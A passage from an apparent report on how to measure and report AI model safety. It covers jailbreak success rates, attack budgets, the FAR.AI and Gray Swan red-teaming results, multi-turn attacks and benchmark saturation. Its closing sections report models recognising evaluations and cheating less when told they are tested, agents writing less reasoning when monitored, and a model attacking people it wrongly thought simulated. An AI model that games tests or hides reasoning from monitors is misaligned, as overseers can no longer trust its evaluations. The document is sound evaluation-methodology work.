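Grades for different hazards aren't comparable either, because each hazard has its own reference score. In MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, "Good" covers unsafe-response rates of 5.6% to 16.7% for hate and 12.2% to 36.6% for indiscriminate weapons. A model with a 20% rate on both would be "Fair" on hate and "Good" on weapons. Few buyers would guess that a model could earn a "Good" after being marked unsafe on more than a third of weapons prompts, though the true rates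 are probably lower because MLCommons' judge tends to flag too many answers.

The jailbreak grades can also hide a large resilience gap. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* sets the grade boundaries at unsafe-response rates of 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies a reference rate of about 15.4%. A model whose rate rose from 8% on plain prompts to 23% under attack would be graded "Good" both times. Another whose rate rose from 23% to 24% would drop from "Good" to "Fair".

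In version 1.0, the reference is the second-best of the smaller models on plain prompts. Only three smaller models completed the test, so every relative grade depends on the middle one. MLCommons had selected ten models, but two dropped out after a hosting company changed its service. If either was a smaller model, its absence may have changed the reference and therefore other models' grades.

The reference score also has a margin of error. If the reference model gave 30 unsafe answers to the 264 plain prompts, its rate would be 11.4%, with a Wilson interval of 8.1% to 15.8%. A model with a rate of 15% would be "Good" if the reference's true rate were 11.4%, but "Fair" if it were 8.1%. A publisher that uses relative grades should print each model's unsafe-response rates beside them, along with the reference model's name, rate and margin. It should also keep testing the original reference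 model in later releases and show the grade each new model would get against it.

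## Reporting resistance to attackers who adapt

MLCommons fixed its attacks before the full test began, but a real attacker can see what a model refuses and change the prompt. The attacker can also copy every attack in the fixed set. If the judge marked the answers correctly, the share of requests for which at least one of these attacks worked is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. The test can't show how much more a persistent attacker could achieve. That depends on the attack budget, so publishers should report the budget beside every attack success rate.

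### Success after many attempts

If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

It's tempting to put a model's average success rate into this formula, but that gives the wrong answer when some requests are easier to break than others. The three invented models below all have an average success rate of 1% per attempt:

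| Attempts per request | Every request fails 1% of the time | Half fail 2% of the time, half never | 1% always fail, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these models. It can also rank models in the wrong order. A model that always fails on 5% of requests and never on the rest looks five times worse than the first model after one attempt (5% against 1%), but much better after 100 (5% against 63%). The first model is therefore the better choice for a buyer worried about casual misuse, but not for one worried about persistent attackers.

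The simplest way to get the whole curve is to make all the attempts, but 100 attempts at each of 300 requests produce 30,000 answers to judge for every model. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) offers a cheaper method. The tester makes a few attempts at each request and uses the results to estimate how the chance of success varies between requests. The method assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, α and β. The predicted success rate after N attempts is then

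1 − B(α, β + N) ÷ B(α, β)

where B is a standard mathematical function, the beta function. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average is again 1% per attempt, but most requests almost never fail and a few fail often. The predicted rate after 100 attempts is only 22%.

Predicting attack success rates far beyond the number of attempts tested is risky. Suppose each attack attempt on a model succeeds 2% of the time for half of the requests and never for the other half. A second model is the same, except that attempts on the other half succeed 0.1% of the time. After 10 attempts per request, the overall success rates are 9.1% for the first model and 9.6% for the second, a difference few tests could detect. After 1,000 attempts, they are 50% and 82%. A publisher that prints a predicted curve should mark where the measurements end.

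All these calculations also assume that attempts don't build on one another. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt, so the real curve can rise faster than the calculated one.

### Attempts until the first failure

PRISM Eval's *LLM Robustness Leaderboard v1* estimated how many attempts the company's adaptive attacker needed to get a harmful answer, rather than how often it succeeded in a fixed number of attempts. The attacker always succeeded eventually against 37 of the 41 models, so a table of final success rates would have put those 37 in joint last place. The number of attempts needed, however, differed about 300-fold between models.

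This is a much more useful comparison. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, an attacker needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average. A 300-fold spread could therefore mean that one model takes an average of two attempts to break and another takes 600.

The average number of attempts becomes unreliable when the tester gives up on some requests. Suppose nine requests out of ten each take 10 attempts, and the tester abandons the tenth after 1,000. The average is 10 if the tester leaves out the tenth request and 109 if it counts as 1,000 attempts. If the tester had continued to 10,000 without success, the average would have been 1,009. The median is 10 in all three cases. A publisher could print the median, the number of requests that never succeeded, and the number of attempts at which the tester stopped.

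### Budgets of people and time

Attempts by human attackers are harder to compare. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack AI models without knowing which ones they are. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, and 2.8% worked. Success rates for the 24 ranked models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt on a given model had the same chance of working, 100 attempts would break the first model 26% of the time and the second almost always.

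Entrants clearly didn't all have the same chance of breaking a model. Only 1,179 people broke any model at all, although the average entrant made about 1,260 attempts. If each attempt had a 2.8% chance of success, practically anyone who made that many would have succeeded. Many entrants probably sent a few messages and left, while the successful ones averaged 133 breaks each. A contest's break rate therefore depends partly on who enters and how long they stay.

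The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt, and in this contest Gray Swan counts every message as one. An attacker who spends 19 messages setting up an attack and succeeds on the twentieth has a success rate of 5%, the same as someone who sends 20 unrelated requests and succeeds once by luck. Reporting the share of people who broke each model, alongside the rate per message, would help separate skill from persistence.

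Hours are easier for a buyer to picture. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months. The testers broke every system they tried, so a success rate would have stayed at 100% while the time required increased 42-fold. Safeguards against biological misuse took five hours to break, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

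Specialists get more done in an hour than beginners, and testers get faster with practice, so a publisher should say how experienced its testers were and whether they had already attacked earlier versions of the model. It shouldn't estimate resistance from the model's general ability, since Davies found that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

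A time limit on its own is little help in ranking models. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), which relies on GAO's summary, reports that each produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours, but one might have taken 20 minutes and another 11 hours. GAO also gave each platform only one of two scenarios and used letters instead of names in its results, so nobody can rank the models from them.

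### FAR.AI's test of four models

FAR.AI measures the attack budget in dollars. For its July 2026 leaderboard, Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through the developers' own services, so the results reflect any filters the developers run there.

The test uses 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. AI models drafted most of them. Half ask for technical information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these requests. The other half openly state a harmful aim.

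Timm and colleagues first sent each request ten times without any attack. Claude Fable 5 never gave harmful help. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro looked equally safe without an attack, as each gave harmful help at least once for one request. Grok 4.5 did so for 15 requests.

FAR.AI collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from public sources. These can combine in more than 100 million valid ways, which FAR.AI calls variants. It tested 1,000 random variants and 500 chosen by one experienced tester.

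Running all 1,500 on every request would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so FAR.AI used a three-stage filter:

1. It tried each variant on 8 requests per domain. A variant had to succeed on at least 4 to continue in that domain.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 different requests, and they had to succeed on at least 12.
3. It ran the remaining variants on all 72 requests in the domain. Those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

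The filter probably discarded few good attacks. A variant that truly works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of getting through the first two stages, before allowing for judge errors.

The table counts a variant once if it was universal in at least one domain:

| Model | Random variants | Rate | Expert-chosen variants | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 6.3% | 385 of 500 | 77.0% |
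| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 1.8% | 231 of 500 | 46.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0 of 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0 of 500 | 0% |

The counts understate how much the expert helped, because the expert's list was half as long. The number of jailbreaks rose about 6-fold for Grok and 13-fold for Gemini, but the share of variants that worked rose 12-fold and 26-fold. An attacker choosing at random from the longer list would need to try about 16 variants on average to jailbreak Grok and 56 to jailbreak Gemini. With the expert's list, the averages would be 1.3 and 2.2.

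Gemini's advantage over Grok also shrank. Grok's failure rate was 3.5 times Gemini's under random search but 1.7 times under the expert's attacks, so how much safer Gemini is depends on the attacker's skill.

The order of the two models is less doubtful. The Wilson intervals for random search are 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini, so they don't overlap. Intervals for the expert's results would be harder to interpret, because one person produced those results and another expert might have chosen a better or worse list.

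Timm and colleagues also compared average success rates across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains. Random search mostly did well where the expert did (a correlation of 0.93). They conclude that expertise exploited the same weak points more effectively instead of finding new ones. That is plausible for Grok and Gemini, but we can't tell from this correlation whether Claude and GPT have weak points that neither method reached.

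Filters may explain some of the differences between domains. Random search found universal jailbreaks for Gemini in every domain except biology. Google's service blocked at least 97% of plain biology requests before the model answered, but under 3% in every other domain. The judge's high error rate in biology may also have hidden some successful attacks.

Anthropic's service blocked every plain request to Claude Fable 5 before the model wrote anything. Fable's ranking therefore partly reflects its filters, and a customer shouldn't assume that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, would do as well.

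### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI's cost formula multiplies the price of one attempt by the number of variants the attacker tries before one works and by the number of attempts per variant. It also adjusts for near-duplicates. Ten minor versions of one jailbreak idea give a higher cost than ten separate ideas because they are harder to find at random.

The imagined attacker tries each variant on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than 4 succeed. Otherwise, the attacker continues to 103 attempts to make sure the variant is reliable. Timm and colleagues also calculate the cost for an attacker who skips the 8-request check and makes all 103 attempts with every variant. A simpler measure is the amount FAR.AI spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

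| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending per jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | None found |
| Attacker who does a quick check first, median domain | $164 | $393 | More than $14,200 |
| Attacker who fully tests every variant, median domain | $925 | $3,300 | More than $14,200 |

The models rank in the same order on all three measures, but their relative prices differ widely. Gemini costs 4.8 times as much to break as Grok on the first measure and 2.4 times as much on the second. The differences between measures are even larger for individual domains. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, lists Grok's cyber domain as the weakest, at $24. In the full report, breaking that domain costs $206 for the attacker who does a quick check, the highest price among Grok's four breakable domains. This may be because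 Grok's cyber jailbreaks were mostly versions of the same idea, which the second measure adjusts for and the first doesn't.

The announcement's $58 figure for Grok is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology. But the announcement states that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. Anyone quoting the price should include its definition.

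Timm and colleagues varied the formula's settings to see whether the order would change. Across different versions of the quick check, Grok's median cost ranged from $120 to $925 and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300, but Grok's was lower at every setting. The order also held when they varied the 75% bar between 60% and 90%, and when they had the attacker make between 21 and 441 attempts to confirm a jailbreak.

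These checks are good evidence that the order doesn't depend on how the results are counted. But they all reuse the same attacks and the same judge's scores, so they can't show whether other attacks would change the order.

The prices are also artificial in that raising the bar for a universal jailbreak lowers its estimated cost, even though a more reliable attack shouldn't be cheaper to find. This happens largely because the formula requires 103 attempts to confirm a jailbreak when the bar is 75%, but only 25 when it's 90%. A real attacker doesn't need that confirmation and can stop as soon as one answer is useful.

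### Where the $14,200 comes from

FAR.AI's claim that costs differ more than a hundredfold depends on the $14,200 figure, because the largest ratio between two measured costs in the table is under five. When a model has no universal jailbreaks, FAR.AI uses the rule of three to set a minimum cost instead.

The same $14,200 appears for every combination of model and domain without a successful attack, including Grok and Gemini in biology. The figure is also the same with or without the quick check, although the check makes attacks on Grok in other domains about five to seven times cheaper. The cost of breaking a model should depend on its fees and the attacker's method, so $14,200 looks like a general limit that FAR.AI applied to all these combinations.

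Grok's results suggest that this limit is too high. FAR.AI's random search against Grok found 63 jailbreaks at $58 each, for a total of about $3,650. It found no universal jailbreak in biology among 1,000 variants, so by the rule of three there could be about 3 per 1,000. At that rate, someone who repeated the search could expect to find one for about $1,200, a twelfth of FAR.AI's minimum.

Readers can't do the same calculation for Claude and GPT without knowing what FAR.AI spent on them. If the result were also about $1,200, both would still be harder to break than Grok and Gemini, but the spread would be about 20-fold instead of more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI could settle this by publishing its spending on each model.

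The limit applies to an attacker's average cost, though Timm and colleagues also describe it as the least that an attacker will have to spend, with 95% confidence. If 0.3% of variants worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100, at less than a third of the average cost.

### What finding no jailbreaks can show

Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 variants is good evidence that they are rarer for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol than for Grok, but weak evidence that none exist. An attacker needs only one, and by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of variants could still work, which is about 300,000 in a space of 100 million.

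The 300,000 figure assumes that FAR.AI sampled the space evenly, which it didn't quite do. It gave each of 23 main strategies a roughly equal share of the sample. If some strategies allow far more combinations than others, the sample underrepresents them, and the true maximum could be higher or lower.

The expert's 500 failures may be more informative. They are consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.6% for variants chosen this way. On Grok and Gemini, the expert's success rate was at least 12 times the rate for random variants. If the same were true of Claude and GPT, at most about 0.05% of random variants would work, or 50,000 in 100 million. But an expert who knows what usually works may have less of an advantage against models that resist the usual attacks.

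The most important limit is that Timm and colleagues exclude all adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, because running them on so many variants and requests would cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The exclusion could therefore overstate robustness most for Claude and GPT. FAR.AI's dollar figure is the price of a random search with FAR.AI's tools, and a buyer shouldn't read it as the price of breaking the model.

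The actual price might be higher for a newcomer, because the formula leaves out the work of building the tools, and much lower for a skilled attacker who learns from each refusal. FAR.AI makes both points itself and says it held back some attacks.

An attacker may not need a universal jailbreak either. A model could be vulnerable to hundreds of jailbreak variants that each work on 70% of requests and still have a minimum price of $14,200. GAO's testers needed only one feasible plan from each platform, and they got one from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They may have used older models than FAR.AI did, but the two results would be compatible even on the same models. Publishing the highest success rate of any variant would show readers how close a model came to the 75% bar.

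The leaderboard also covers only four models, a small part of the market, so Grok's last place means only that it ranked below three others. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported that low-skill attackers succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

FAR.AI promised to add new models as developers release them, but its July report doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, which both came out in November. In Gray Swan's chemical test, 1.4% of single attempts broke GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and 5.7% broke Gemini 4 Neon's. In its biological test, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. OpenAI was ahead of Google in FAR.AI's test too, but these rates don't convert into FAR.AI's prices, because Gray Swan counts individual breaks and FAR.AI counts attacks that work on most of a domain.

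### A minimum standard

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires a developer to have reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably elicit help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI chose attacks that developers can already defend against with publicly described methods, which several developers use in their products.

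The standard is a minimum, and one universal jailbreak from the list is enough to show that a model doesn't meet it. FAR.AI found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is much harder to show that a model meets the standard, because a tester can try only a tiny share of the possible variants. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an accurate table entry would be "no failure found in 1,500 variants".

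FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. It would be useful for ruling products out, since a supplier that fails can fix the problem with known methods, but a pass would be poor evidence of security, because version 1.0 excludes adaptive attacks and covers only two kinds of misuse. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks improve, so any result should be reported with the version number and test date.

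### One message against a conversation

Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models, by Conley and Chang, includes attackers who adapt. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 attack prompts. In the multi-turn test, an attacker could revise its approach over a conversation, and there were 6,986 attacks in total across the 15 models. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection.

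Here are nine of the models, with each one's place among the nine in brackets:

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% (1) | 11.2% (2) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% (2) | 24.7% (4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% (3) | 23.5% (3) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% (4) | 73.4% (8) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% (5) | 43.5% (7) |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% (6) | 7.9% (1) |
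| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% (7) | 88.3% (9) |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% (8) | 28.9% (5) |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% (9) | 30.9% (6) |

Gemini 3 Pro's fall is far too large to be chance, but other changes could be. With about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 have margins of error of nearly 4 points, but their rates differ by only 1.2 points. Nova 2 Lite's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is also within the margin of error for the difference.

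Because the attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model, the true margins could be up to about 2.2 times as wide.

Amazon's three Nova models appear to become safer when an attacker has more turns. With the same requests and equally skilled attackers, extra turns can't make a model safer, since an attacker who is allowed a conversation could begin with the single prompt and stop if it worked. The models probably appear safer because the two tests used different attacks and subjects. Conley and Chang chose many of their prompts because they were hard for models to resist, and the single-turn set may have included many that worked especially well on Nova.

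The same problem affects the models that did worse in conversation. Part of Gemini's 55-point rise may come from harder requests. A fairer comparison would use the same requests for each model in both tests and count a conversation as a success if the attacker got what they originally requested. The publisher could then report success after one turn, two turns and so on, as a curve like the one for repeated attempts.

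How the tester counts attacks would also matter less. Conley and Chang report the share of individual attacks that succeed, and their average conversation contains nearly five attacks. If each attack on GPT-5.4 independently had the reported 24.7% chance of success, about 74% of conversations would contain at least one success. If the attacks in a conversation always succeeded or failed together, about 25% would. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the model would want to know which figure is closer to the actual rate.

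Conley and Chang recommend that publishers report both tests and break down the multi-turn results by type of strategy. The average success rate differed by only about 10 points across the five types they compared, but within each type the best and worst models were at least 79 points apart. They also recommend reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, as they did for 8 of the 15 models. That rule is useful for deciding what to investigate, but the gap shouldn't count against a model until the tester has checked that the requests were comparable.

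Their clearest comparison is between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, because they differ in only one setting. Turning on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before answering, cut the multi-turn success rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. A ranking that lists "Grok 4.1 Fast" without the setting could be wrong by 45 points for a customer who uses the setting that wasn't tested.

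## Detecting and reporting saturation

Adaptive attacks can reveal differences between models that look equally safe on plain requests. On easier tests, the top scores bunch together as models improve, until their order no longer shows which model is safer.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores differ by no more than the margin of error and are close to the highest possible score. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. A buyer should treat a tie between five models that are each vulnerable to about 60% of attacks very differently from a tie between five that resist every attack, even though both groups may be equally impossible to rank.

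The highest possible score can be below 100%. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, a perfectly safe model will score about 98%, so models clustered at 98% have already reached the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues describe a similar problem with SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, where OpenAI found that some automatic checks rejected correct solutions.

A fixed cut-off is a poor substitute for these two conditions. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), which covers reasoning tests, counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%. On a safety test, a model with that score could still help with one harmful request in five.

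### Measuring what a test still separates

A publisher can detect saturation from results it already has. Here are three releases of an invented ranking, all using the same 300 prompts and judge. The first row covers the five models from the earlier table of rank intervals.

| Release | Unsafe answers from the top five models | Pairs that differ by more than the error | Prompts on which the five got different verdicts |
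|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6, 12, 24, 27, 60 | 8 of 10 | 54 |
| Second | 3, 5, 9, 14, 20 | 5 of 10 | 17 |
| Third | 0, 1, 1, 2, 4 | 0 of 10 | 4 |

The comparisons are paired and assume the best case for telling models apart, in which each model fails on every prompt that a safer model fails on. With ten pairs to compare, telling two models apart requires a result that equally safe models would produce less than 0.5% of the time. Nine prompts on which the same model fails and the other doesn't are enough, since 2 × (½)⁹ is about 0.4%, but eight are not.

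If the best model has no failures, another model must have at least nine before the test can distinguish them, whether the test has 300 prompts or 3,000. Adding prompts that every leading model refuses therefore makes a benchmark bigger without improving the ranking.

The last column is the easiest to explain to readers. In the third release, the top five models got the same result on 296 of the 300 prompts, so those prompts don't help rank them. On some of the other four, the results may differ only because a model or the judge was inconsistent, so it's worth rerunning those four and counting how many separate the models the same way both times.

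*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treats a question in an ability test as saturated once the three strongest reference models answer it correctly on their first attempt, then checks its results with stricter rules that require up to eight models to do so. A safety tester could label prompts in the same way. Prompts that every model fails don't separate models either, but they are worth reviewing by hand because they could reveal a shared weakness or a judge that always marks that kind of answer wrongly.

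The trend matters because writing good prompts takes time. By the second release, the test could no longer separate three of the eight pairs it once separated, and work on harder prompts should have started then.

### What the Rasch model adds

Counting prompts treats them all alike. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, estimates how hard each prompt is and how able each model is from the same table of results. It gives the chance of a correct response as

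p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(z − θ))

where θ is the model's ability and z is the prompt's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. When ability is 4 units higher, the chance is 98%.

Suppose two models have abilities of 4 and 5. On prompts with a difficulty of 0, they respond correctly 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, and a tester would need about 1,500 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On prompts with a difficulty of 4, the rates are 50% and 73%, so about 66 prompts per model are enough.

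Stanford AIMS fitted this model to XSTest, using 81 AI models' responses to 450 prompts (36,450 in all). It estimated the abilities and difficulties from 80% of the responses and checked the predictions against the other 20%. When a correct response from that 20% was paired with an incorrect one, the fitted model gave the correct response the higher chance of being correct in about 90% of pairs.

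That is a good fit, and it is compatible with the database's "saturated" label for XSTest, because it is much easier to predict that a weak model will fail on a hard prompt than to decide which of two excellent models is better. The Rasch model can't give a finite ability estimate to a model with a perfect score, because raising the estimate always improves the fit.

XSTest also suits the method imperfectly. It rewards models both for answering harmless requests and for refusing dangerous ones, but the Rasch model estimates only one ability per model. A model that refuses too much and one that helps too readily will get the same ability estimate if their total scores match. Fitting the harmless and dangerous requests separately would show whether both sets are saturated.

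Large benchmarks can also become saturated. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* has 995 hostile prompts taken from people's attempts to attack models, over twice as many as XSTest, and is also labeled saturated. AIMS gives that label to four of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, including this one. If those four no longer separate the leading models, their order in the average depends largely on the fifth, and readers may mistake that average for a broad measure of safety.

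### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 widely used text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. The 60 benchmarks are general tests of language models, and no equivalent count seems to exist for safety tests alone.

Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the two scores are identical and close to 0 when the gap is large relative to its standard error. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high.

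The count of 29 depends heavily on the index's use of the square root of the number of prompts instead of the number itself. Akhtar and colleagues do this to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, but it makes the errors much larger. Suppose the best model gives 3 unsafe answers to 300 prompts and the fifth gives 15. With all 300 prompts counted, the index is 0.0002, or "very low" saturation. With the square root, the test counts as 17 prompts and the index is 0.62, near the top of the "moderate" range. Only 18% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category when the researchers used the full number of prompts. The benchmarks' ranking by saturation was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.92.

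A publisher checking its own test should therefore use the actual number of independent prompts. The index is better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding when to retire one.

The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, though chance could explain a difference of this size. Benchmarks with more prompts were less saturated, but this is partly built into the index, since more prompts mean a smaller error.

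### What a near-perfect score can support

If a model gave no unsafe answers to the 264 plain prompts in MLCommons' jailbreak test, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its unsafe-response rate at about 1.1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000. Even with a bound of 0.1%, a service that receives a million harmful requests a month could give 1,000 unsafe answers in that month.

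Two models with no recorded failures can have very different true failure rates. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 27% chance of completing 264 prompts without a failure, and it would then tie with any other model that had no failures, even one whose true rate is 50 times lower.

To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 answers if none fail, about 4,750 if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail. The tester has to choose the number in advance. A tester who plans for 3,000, sees a failure and continues until the bound drops below 0.1% has given the model extra chances to pass, so the confidence is no longer 95%.

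This affects claims about MLCommons' highest grade, which requires an unsafe-answer rate of about 0.1% or less. On 12,000 prompts, a model could give 12 unsafe answers and have a measured rate of exactly 0.1%, but its true rate could be as high as 0.16%. Only a result of six or fewer unsafe answers would show with 95% confidence that its true rate was below 0.1%.

Variants of the same prompts are a poor substitute for new prompts, because a model that resists one variant may usually resist the rest. MLCommons makes roughly 2,900 attacked prompts from 264 requests. If a model had no failures on them, that result could then support an upper bound on its failure rate much nearer 1.1% than 0.1%.

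Judge errors also matter more when the rate of unsafe answers is near zero. If a judge misses 23.6% of unsafe answers, as FAR.AI's did in its validation sample, 3,000 answers with no flags put an upper bound of 0.13% on the true rate, and the tester needs about 3,900 to lower that bound to 0.1%. Wrongly flagging safe answers can be worse. A judge that does so 1% of the time would flag about 30 of a perfect model's 3,000 answers, so people need to check every flagged answer before publishing a rate this low.

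### Why a score might be high

A high score may mean that models have become safer. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news if the test was valid and the models have mastered the task. A publisher should try to find out whether both conditions hold before replacing the test, because the answer changes what the old scores mean.

The developer might instead have trained the model on the test's prompts, which researchers call contamination. A leaked knowledge test gives away the answers, but the correct response to most safety prompts is to refuse, and training on a harmful request alone doesn't teach a model to refuse it. Training on the request together with a refusal does, and published test results often contain both.

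To check for contamination, a tester can write new prompts meant to be as hard as the old ones. Suppose a model gives 1 unsafe answer to 300 old prompts and 12 to 300 new ones. The difference is 3.7 percentage points with a margin of error of 2.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the new prompts may be harder. To help rule that out, the tester can run both sets on a model finished before the old prompts became public, since it can't have learned them. If that model does equally well on both sets, the newer model's gap probably comes from familiarity with the old prompts.

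A developer can also tune a model to a type of test without seeing the prompts. It might train the model on thousands of blunt requests in the same style, and the model would then do well on new prompts too, as long as they were equally blunt. Restyled tasks like those of Galisai and colleagues can reveal this tuning, because the model fails when the style changes. The improvement still protects against people who ask bluntly, but it doesn't justify a general claim about safety.

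### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's tests of models before their release. In one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

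The 96% figure counts runs in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. It could do that without being sure and without changing its behaviour, so the figure doesn't show that 96% of its good behaviour was an act. The rate could also be quite different on a list of harmful requests, because this was a test for misaligned behaviour.

The figure weakens the simplest check on a score, which is to look only at runs where the model didn't suspect a test. If the model suspects a test in 96% of 300 runs, only 12 are left. Even if it didn't fail in any of them, its true failure rate in such runs could be as high as 22%. Those 12 runs may also be unusual in other ways, such as being more realistic.

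Anthropic's own figure for the same model is much lower because it measures something narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means that a judge, using readings of the model's internal state, connected the awareness to a concrete choice. A ranking needs information on whether these choices made the model look safer and by how much, but cheema complains that Anthropic says little about this.

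The effect can be large. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

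Fable 5.2 does better whether or not the models know about the test, but its lead doubles from 23 points to 46 when they do. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, using one artificial environment, and calls it very tentative. It is still a clear example of how awareness of a test could distort the gap between two models in a ranking.

Awareness doesn't always improve scores, though. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one both changed the results substantially, but in opposite directions. The gaps were largest for the models that most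 often stated a wrong guess about the purpose, which suggests that some of them failed because they thought they were being tested on something else.

A publisher therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a few points from every model's score. It can run some prompts with and without a line announcing the test, as peralice did, but finding no change wouldn't prove that awareness has no effect. If a model already suspects a test in 96% of runs, the line can introduce that suspicion in only the other 4%. Comparing the test with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is more informative, but usually only the developer has the data.

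Counting how often models mention suspecting a test isn't a fair way to compare them either. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored. A model that rarely mentions a test may be unaware of it, or may leave that out of its written reasoning. The problem extends beyond one developer. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

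Unsafe behaviour remains good evidence of a problem even when the model suspects a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated, though in the original incident they were real. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem whatever the model believed about its situation. Good behaviour under suspicion is weaker evidence, so recognition of tests undermines a near-perfect score more than a poor one.

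### Retiring, hiding and renewing prompts

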